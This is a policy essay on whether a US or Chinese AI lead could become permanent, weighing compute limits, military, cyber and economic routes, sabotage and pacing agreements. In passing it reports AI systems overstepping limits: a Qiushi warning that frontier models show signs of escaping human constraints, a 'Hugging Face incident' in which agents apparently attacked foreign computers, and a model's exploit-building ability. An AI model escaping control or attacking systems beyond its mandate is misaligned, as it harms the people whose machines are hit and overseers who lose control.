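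People who doubt that AI research could speed up very much often cite limits on compute. AI systems that do research may think faster than people, but they still have to test their ideas, and large experiments need chips and time.

Suppose researchers spend 80 per cent of a project's time thinking and programming and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. If AI reduced the thinking and programming time to zero, the project would still take a fifth as long as before, so research would become at most five times faster, however clever the AI was.

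The other side replies that better researchers also need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models and stop a failing run early. The waiting time would also shrink, and the fivefold limit would disappear. So the dispute is about how far skill can replace chips. If each discovery needs a certain minimum of computing, progress will soon depend on how fast a country adds chips. But if skill can keep reducing that minimum, each improvement in software might lead to the next for a long time without new hardware.

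In Forethought's version of the growth equation, runaway growth can occur even if the supply of compute stays constant, because better algorithms substitute for extra chips. But the equation assumes that AI labour is what research needs, and leaves largely open whether many brilliant researchers would have to wait for the same computers.

The biggest recent breakthroughs came from companies with a lot of compute, which gives the sceptics some support. But people did almost all of that research, so it doesn't show how few chips much better researchers could get by with. Solomonoff's version of the explosion would depend even more on hardware because it requires new generations of chips. Ord notes that developing them has taken growing amounts of labour and money, and that factories can't switch to a new kind of chip quickly.

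A compute bottleneck would weaken a permanent lead, but a temporary one could still do harm. If research became only five times faster, a six-month lead would be worth two and a half years of normal progress, which is a factor of 32 at today's fourfold annual growth (4^2.5). Ord makes a similar point with a tenfold speed-up, which would deliver a decade of progress every year even if the curve of progress kept its usual shape.

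Other limits could apply to the areas that matter most for power. AI has improved quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord warns that progress might level off in fields with no reliable way to score an answer, even if a developer had unlimited effective compute. Diplomacy and military strategy are probably such fields. Rendall and colleagues mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. A country could therefore be far ahead in software for some time before it was far ahead in weapons or manufacturing.

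### A Chinese leader with fewer chips

In most versions of the argument, the leading country also has the most resources. But if China took the lead, it would probably have better models while the United States had more compute.

Parrack's estimate of a 1.9-fold American advantage in research speed implies that the American company's *k* in the runaway equation is 1.9 times its Chinese rival's. A company's time to runaway is 1/(*kA*), so the company with the larger *kA* gets there first. The Chinese company would get there first only if its models were more than 1.9 times as capable as the American ones.

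If China were ahead by less than that, it would lose its lead during takeoff. Suppose Chinese models were 1.5 times as capable and China was 12 months from runaway. The United States would be about nine and a half months away, and would overtake China in a little under seven months. So even very strong feedback does not guarantee that the initial leader stays ahead.

At a growth rate of fourfold a year, a 1.9-fold advantage in capability equals about five and a half months of progress. The United States is now roughly eight months ahead. To reach a runaway first, China would therefore need to gain more than 13 months on the United States before the feedback became strong. The safety rules that Scott Alexander assessed would delay American developers by about five days. Even if the United States paused for a full year while China continued at its usual pace, China would be only about four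 months ahead. The United States would still be on course to reach a runaway first, provided that it kept its compute and returned to full speed in time.

Several things could lower that threshold:

- If an American law halved the compute that companies could use for research, the American advantage in speed would fall to about 1.3, and a Chinese lead of around two and a half months would be enough.
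- If China merged its four largest developers, almost any Chinese lead would last until takeoff unless American companies merged too.
- If Washington sold China enough chips to bring the companies level, the American advantage would disappear altogether.

The American advantage would also shrink if software could improve itself with very little compute. Compute bottlenecks would slow China more than America. Someone who fears a permanent Chinese lead therefore has to assume that chips matter little in the final stage of AI research, which is hard to reconcile with the view that export controls are essential to keeping China behind. Both could be true if chips mattered a great deal until self-improvement began and much less afterwards. But then the controls would help America reach self-improvement first, and China could gain a permanent lead only if something else cancelled out their effect.

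Suppose, finally, that the present positions were reversed and China was eight months ahead when the feedback became strong, with models about two and a half times as capable as American ones. If China was then 12 months from runaway, the United States would be almost 16 months from it. One month before China reached runaway, its models would be about nine times as capable as American ones if neither country copied the other. But the United States would still reach runaway only about four months after China. To make its lead permanent, China would have to use its advantage to gain control of American AI development within roughly that time.

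## Whether an AI lead could be turned into lasting power over a rival

A rival could still catch up unless the leading country used its better models to disarm the rival, cripple its computers, outgrow its economy, or control the customers and standards it depends on. A lead of a few months would probably be too short for any of these unless AI capabilities improved very fast. Even then, attacking a rival with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous.

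### Military superiority

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a lead in superintelligence would win wars. He compares it with the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively.

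Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with RAND. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against an American invasion. More tanks or money would not change that, even if AI supplied them.

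An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying nearly all the enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched, or by stopping nearly all of them afterwards. Thousands of things would have to go right. If the attack had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Backups would improve those odds, but the attacker could never test its estimate of them, because it couldn't rehearse the attack. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in March 2026. The defender could also add decoys, or even hide bombs in the attacker's cities in advance.

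Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that cost has always been the obstacle to overcoming a rival's nuclear deterrent. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which could make it affordable to track submarines with radar satellites and to put interceptors in orbit.

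His figures don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile, and his example of a winning defence uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending. Eliminating everything else, including research and administration, would reduce their costs only two- or threefold, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production.

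The speed of technical progress is a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. The United States began building its first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that it might be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary on such a schedule. In a scenario from a paper published by OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would have advanced 50 years beyond the level expected at the class's retirement.

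Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces a military advantage faster than the rival can adapt. Filling the oceans with sensors or building a missile shield would take time, and the rival would see it happening. But a country might get much better at analysing data it already collects, and its rival might not notice until too late.

How sure would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

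*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *I* is negligible, a leader who is 90 per cent sure of success needs a prize worth 11 per cent of *D*, and one who is 99 per cent sure needs a prize worth only 1 per cent. Overconfidence in an AI system's estimate could therefore be very dangerous. But real leaders may be more cautious than the formula implies. The United States, for example, did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to disarm the Soviet Union.

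The paper argues that no similar restraint applies to a race to AI of human level or above, because the loser could not strike back. That assumes the winner would dominate in every domain, including nuclear weapons, and Fearon disputes this. He is probably right if takeoff takes years, but if it takes weeks, nobody can be very confident about how much of the loser's ability to strike back would survive.

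But nuclear deterrence protects a country's own territory much better than its interests abroad. Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that swarms of autonomous weapons could cause havoc without obviously crossing a red line for nuclear retaliation.

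Attacking Taiwan seems the most plausible military way for China to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because a successful attack would damage the American advantage in compute without threatening American soil. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, and the United States might risk nuclear war to prevent the attack.

### Cyber operations

The clearest evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It turned Firefox flaws discovered by an earlier Anthropic model into working attacks 181 times, while the earlier model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. A search that cost less than $20,000 also found a 27-year-old flaw in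 OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

A country with such a model has an advantage until its rival either repairs its systems or gets an equally good model. Repairs were slow at first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, developers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious ones before reporting them. A repair also helps only those who install it, and Mythos Preview can turn recently repaired flaws into attacks on machines without the update.

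Rivals were not far behind. On 13 June, less than ten weeks after the announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that in targeted tests it was roughly level with Mythos at finding flaws. But finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that the next version rivalled Mythos at hacking.

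The leader's exclusive advantage therefore lasted between two and six months. If many of the flaws were still unfixed by then, each country could attack the other, which would be dangerous but would not let either one dominate.

A lead of the same length may matter more in the future, because AI's hacking ability is growing faster. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that this ability doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An eight-month lead would mean twice the rival's ability at the first rate and more than three times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though that may have been a one-time jump.

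To make its lead permanent by hacking, China would have to keep American companies from training better models. It could delete files, corrupt training runs or shut down power to data centres, but companies can restore backups and disconnect important machines. Fearon similarly argues that a cyberattack would disable nuclear command networks only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical force.

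Repeated attacks could make a lead last longer, but each would risk discovery and retaliation. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws before releasing their software. They are less optimistic about the transition period.

### Economic growth and adoption

An economy that grew much faster than its rival's could eventually outspend it on everything. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could raise growth to tens of per cent a year, so that within a decade the leaders' economies would dwarf everyone else's. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after ten years.

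That calculation assumes that the second country never catches up in AI. If China began growing at 30 per cent and the United States followed eight months later, China would gain only about 17 per cent before American growth matched its own. To make its lead last, China would have to use that modest advantage to keep the United States from following.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a head start of months would matter much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains more power from a technology with uses throughout the economy by adopting it well in many industries than by inventing it first. He found that more than ten such technologies spread slowly. Even in armed forces, electricity took decades to have its full effect, which came mostly from better communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular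 new weapons. If AI took 20 years to spread, an eight-month head start would be about 3 per cent of that time.

Ding used this theory to criticise Anthropic's May 2026 paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. Anthropic had written that a government could deploy a new AI capability on the battlefield in "weeks, not years". Ding replied that Anthropic's evidence came from the war in Ukraine, where people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He also described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. A whole economy or army would have far more to reorganise than that team did.

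He also disputes Anthropic's fear that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. He says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning slow adoption, and that its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

Luong is much more impressed by China. Her paper, *Two Loops*, describes two cycles that strengthen each other. In one, developers download open Chinese models, adapt them and share the results, which others then improve. In the other, factories use the models and collect data that makes the next versions better. Much of this work needs only small models, which are cheap to run and don't require the most advanced chips.

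One of Luong's examples is a factory in Guangdong that used AI and high-definition cameras to inspect its products. Equipment repairs fell by 20 per cent, saving about $140,000 a year. Improvements like this are useful but far from enough to give a country world power. Luong also reports that Chinese developers struggle to get good data. Privacy rules limit sharing, and a founder of Zhipu has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

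Ding and Luong may both be right, since a country can have very advanced factories while millions of its firms barely use software. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on widespread use. If China's bet is the better one, China could gain economically while its models stay behind, whatever rules American frontier developers face.

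The best reply to Ding is that AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories around it and learn new jobs. A capable enough AI system could write the software, plan the changes and do many of the jobs. One reader of Ding's newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers this possibility.

The reply is convincing for work done entirely on computers, including AI research, but weaker for factories and armies. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs a production line, and that thousands of people with different interests and information have to make decisions about it. AI could shorten the resulting delays a good deal without reducing them to weeks. Even great wealth would not make it safe for the leader to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

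### Standards and customers

If switching AI suppliers were very expensive, an early lead could lock customers in. Nobody seems to have measured the cost directly, but companies' behaviour suggests that it is often low. The American search company Perplexity lets subscribers choose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Ding notes. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to Luong. She also quotes a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who roughly estimated that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure may be far too high, but even a much smaller share would mean that the American lead in capability has not locked customers in.

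Price gives companies a strong reason to switch models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. If a company spending $1 million a year on GPT-5.2 had to spend $300,000 rewriting and retesting its product for Kimi K2.5, it would recover that $300,000 in less than five months.

Some customers would find it harder to switch models. A bank or hospital may need months to check a new model's security, and American government tests found DeepSeek's models easier to attack than comparable American ones. Chips are also harder to replace than models, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Huawei's chips.

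Luong warns that American companies could lose the ability to set technical standards, and JPMorganChase thinks China could gain leverage by supplying AI infrastructure to developing countries. Either would reduce American income and influence. But China could not use control of a standard to stop American companies from training better models. Open-weight models, China's main AI export, would also give it less leverage than cloud services, networks and future updates, because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

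### Stopping the leader by sabotage

A country that expected a permanent defeat might act to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any country that tried to dominate through AI. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and eventually strike data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". As with nuclear weapons, each country would hold back from trying to dominate because it expected the other to respond.

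A threat to stop a rival from gaining a decisive AI lead would work only if the country making it could tell that the rival was close, had a way to stop it, and could convince the rival that it would act. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.

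Pimpale argues that sabotage has to come early, because once the lead is large the leader has already trained its best systems. But few governments would risk war early on, while the danger is still hypothetical. Rendall and colleagues still think a country might take the risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself at an explosive rate. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war.

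The threat could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard notes that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and prompt it to move first against Taiwan or American AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that the Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence, hold talks and build trust, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

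RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The paper's later models allow for the fact that real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate.

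Other RAND researchers want to make sabotage less useful. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes preparing the American AI industry to survive an attack, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces during the Cold War.

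If American data centres, chip supplies and electricity supplies could withstand an attack, China would gain less by striking first, and a Chinese lead would be harder to turn into control over American AI. But China could protect its industry in the same way. If China did so and were ahead, the United States would have little hope of stopping it by sabotage and would have to rely on catching up.

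## What China would do if the United States slowed down

China would probably keep going at about its present pace, at least at first. Its government has rejected calls to slow down, and its laws restrict what developers sell to the public much more than what they build. But China would not necessarily speed up either, because its developers may already be moving about as fast as their chips allow, and the Communist Party's theory journal has warned that AI could escape human control.

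### Rules for products, with little about research

China has regulated its AI developers for longer than the United States has. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file.

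The assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and privacy violations. The list doesn't include a model's ability to break out of a test environment or speed up AI research. The Interim Measures also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a very powerful model and use it to build the next one without filing anything. The review of Baidu's chatbot delayed sales but didn't affect research.

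New rules may go further. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to the business news site Caixin (财新网, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The agency also plans safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. These could affect frontier research if they limited training or companies' internal use of models, but reports of the announcement gave no timetable or figures.

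Most of China's existing standards help industry adopt AI. The country had nearly 200 key standards by August (闫, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). It has also led work on 78 international standards, including 49 for specific uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). A separate guideline on generative AI covers deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

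China's official AI safety framework comes closer to the dangers that worry Amodei. It warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Earlier versions of the framework were guidance without legal force.

China has no binding limits on research, but if its leaders decided to slow frontier research, they could probably act faster than Congress. In its campaign against Alibaba and Tencent, Beijing showed that it will restrain its largest technology companies even when doing so hurts their business.

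### Adoption or superintelligence

China's official plans are mainly about using AI. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen experts. One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, pointed to the "AI+" plan, China's biggest AI policy of recent years, which aims to add AI to manufacturing, scientific research and many other fields. Sheehan thinks that Xi Jinping sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, and that Americans judge each new development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts in every field, any closer.

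Chinese developers are more ambitious than the plans suggest. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other companies discuss recursive self-improvement on earnings calls, though Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking this so seriously. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

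Chinese AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions to build superintelligence when they talk to investors. But they do the research, so China could end up racing to superintelligence even if its government cared only about factories, as long as it let the companies continue.

The two countries may also expect AGI to arrive in different ways. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine it arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. Qian suspects that each side's view reflects what it already has, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. If so, a much larger supply of chips might change Chinese thinking.

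jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. A government with the same outlook would see less to gain from racing ahead during an American pause. It would also see less reason to join one.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

The strongest evidence that China's leaders might want to slow down appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative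 Chinese outlet.

This can be read as diplomacy. The essay blames "certain countries" for destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs, and calls for a larger role for the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization. China and 28 other countries founded that organisation in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI*. The essay suggests starting with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would not burden Chinese AI developers. Even Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes talk about AI risk as partly tactical. It calls this "strategic gamesmanship" and includes China's own slogan, that AI safety is a global public good, among its examples.

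There are also good reasons to think the worry is real. *Qiushi* is written in Chinese for Party officials, so it would be a poor outlet for a message aimed only at foreigners. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the warning in an extract, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The theme had already appeared in February, when a commentator for the Party newspaper *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting article appeared in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In a longer extract, Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*, Zeng argued that a country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take global collaboration.

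The two readings are compatible, since a government can believe a warning and also use it against a rival. The November essay doesn't propose a slowdown, which is the bigger problem for anyone hoping China would adopt one. It calls for safety red lines and human control of AI, but also for room for industry to experiment. An article published on the same journal's website in July, after the Hugging Face incident, was more explicit. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), 钟言 (2026) accepted that the risk was real and blamed lax American policy for the incident, but said the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. The article called on leading companies to proceed prudently and set clear limits on what AI agents may decide.

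### How the American debate sounded in Beijing

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's Foreign Ministry responded within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The article also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages.

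Two days later the *Global Times* published Qi's article, in which Chinese experts argued that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused a moratorium were trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

A state newspaper chooses its experts, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese specialists think in private. But the accusation has some basis. Amodei called for tighter chip controls and, according to Reuters, which Chen cites, wanted any slowdown by democracies to be limited so that American companies stayed ahead.

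People with no official role share this distrust. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, that went viral in September. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skills within a year, but saw no point in holding back, because he thought other companies would build the same models anyway. He wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Most of the online comments that Zhang read supported him.

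Liu reasons almost exactly like the Americans who say they can't slow down because China won't. This suggests that some Chinese researchers would welcome a slowdown if they trusted it, but would not trust one led by Anthropic. Zhang adds that political analysts in Beijing look for American motives in balance sheets and polls, and often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. Such analysts would find a slowdown that visibly cost American companies money harder to dismiss than an essay.

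### Talks between September and November

The two governments have started to talk, though on much less ambitious topics than a slowdown. Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have alarmed American officials enough to open a dialogue with China, according to the introduction to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the talks cover pacing. It suggested that the two sides start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

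Xi visited the White House on 24 September and called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The following night the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither commits either country to slow down. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious test of the channel, because an accidental attack by agents on foreign computers could look deliberate.

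A week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global AI rules at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

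The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

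In public, Xi has asked for cooperation on AI safety more consistently than Trump has. Xi risks little by asking while Trump is refusing, and nobody will know how much China would give up until an American government makes a specific offer.

### Three ways China might respond

Suppose that the United States is eight months ahead and works at half its usual pace for a year. It then makes six months' worth of normal progress. The lead that remains depends on China:

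| China's response | Its progress that year, in months at its usual pace | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Follows suit and halves its own pace | 6 | 8 months |
| Slows by a quarter, with less American work to copy | 9 | 5 months |
| Keeps its usual pace | 12 | 2 months |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 15 | China leads by 1 month |

**China might slow down too.** The warnings in *Qiushi* and Xi's statements about human control suggest this. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's rejection in September reflected its rivalry with Washington more than a permanent position. He writes in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China may change its mind if its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. But no Chinese official has offered to slow down, and it would be unwise to rely on a serious accident to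 change that.

Chinese companies also leave some safety work to others. Chorzempa told Thompson that these companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American research into alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and security. If American developers used a slowdown to develop better safety methods, Chinese companies could adopt them without slowing down much themselves.

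**China keeps its pace.** This outcome fits the most evidence. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the September proposal, *Qiushi*'s website ruled out stopping development, and the AI+ plan depends on better models reaching industry. Chinese developers also compete with each other. Thorbecke cites an estimate that the country has nearly 1,000 large language models, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to Chinese rivals as well as American ones. It is less certain that China could keep its usual pace, because its developers would have less to learn from American releases.

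**China speeds up.** Chinese developers' interest in self-improvement gives them a motive, and an American pause would give them a rare chance to lead. But they would need resources that they aren't already using. In the example, China draws level if it works 17 per cent faster for the year, making 14 months' progress in 12. That takes about 36 per cent more research compute, under the square-root rule that fits Parrack's estimates. Huawei probably couldn't supply that much quickly, but large sales of American chips could. A merger between two equal Chinese developers would also be enough, because it would make their research about 41 per cent faster. These are the most likely ways China could speed up enough, and Washington could watch for both and prevent the chip sales.

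### What each side could check

An agreement would have to be verifiable, and according to Singer the science of verification is still "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development. Singer's co-author, Anton Leicht, notes that the industry first has to define a slowdown, which might mean a limit on models' capabilities, on compute, or on how companies divide their resources between research and customers.

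Some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can test released models and estimate the size of large data centres. If advanced chips reported their location, governments could also track many of them. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Evaluators working inside a company could find out by reading its logs, but China would have to let foreigners, or inspectors foreigners trusted, into its best laboratories. A better training method, which might fit in a few pages of notes, is probably impossible to monitor directly.

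A complete shutdown of large data centres would be fairly easy to see, because they would stop drawing power. Parrack and Lifland prefer a cap on research compute alone, which would cost far less but be far harder for inspectors to confirm.

How sure each country must be that the other will slow down depends on what it wants. Suppose China values a joint slowdown at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and slowing alone at 0. If *q* is the chance that the United States keeps a promise to slow down, slowing is worth 3*q* to China and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so China does better by slowing whenever *q* is above one half. If China instead values racing alone at 4, slowing is still worth 3*q*, but racing is worth 3*q* + 1, so China does better by racing no matter how likely the United States is to keep its promise.

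The second case is the prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan thinks the dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, a country gains less by racing while the other holds back, and inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement. If both governments believe that the first to build superintelligence wins permanently, an agreement would need both inspections and penalties large enough to make racing unattractive.

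Some steps need little verification. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, propose starting with technical safety standards, which countries can share whatever their politics. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* adds crisis communication and joint evaluation of risks, and Thorbecke wants direct channels between companies and researchers. These measures would give the United States and China practice exchanging information about dangerous models, though they would not slow either country down.

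### Slowing down before there is a deal

The United States could begin without any agreement if it was willing to use up only part of its lead. Suppose that it started eight months ahead and wanted to stay at least three months ahead. It could then afford to lose five months. The time this allows is

(current lead − safety margin) / (China's pace − America's pace)

with both paces measured against normal progress. At half pace, with China at its usual speed, the slowdown could last ten months (5 ÷ 0.5). If China sped up by a quarter it could last less than seven, and if China slowed by a quarter, 20. The government wouldn't have to predict China's response, since it could test new Chinese models as they came out and speed up again if the margin got too thin.

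If the United States slowed down, it would have to judge its lead carefully, because estimates of China's lag can differ by months even for a single model, and some Chinese models are not public. If AI began improving much faster, there would also be less time to notice a mistake. At today's pace, though, a ten-month lead is long enough to negotiate and to learn whether China's warnings about losing control of AI change what its developers do.

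The United States could slow down in this way without China's consent, but China would be unlikely to agree to the same terms in a treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual one. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also seem to confirm what the *Global Times* told its readers in September. The United States would therefore probably have to offer something as well, such as access to safety research or a gradual easing of chip controls as inspections proved reliable. Inspections would have to work before the controls were relaxed, because easier access to chips would shrink the advantage that made it safe for the United States to slow down first.
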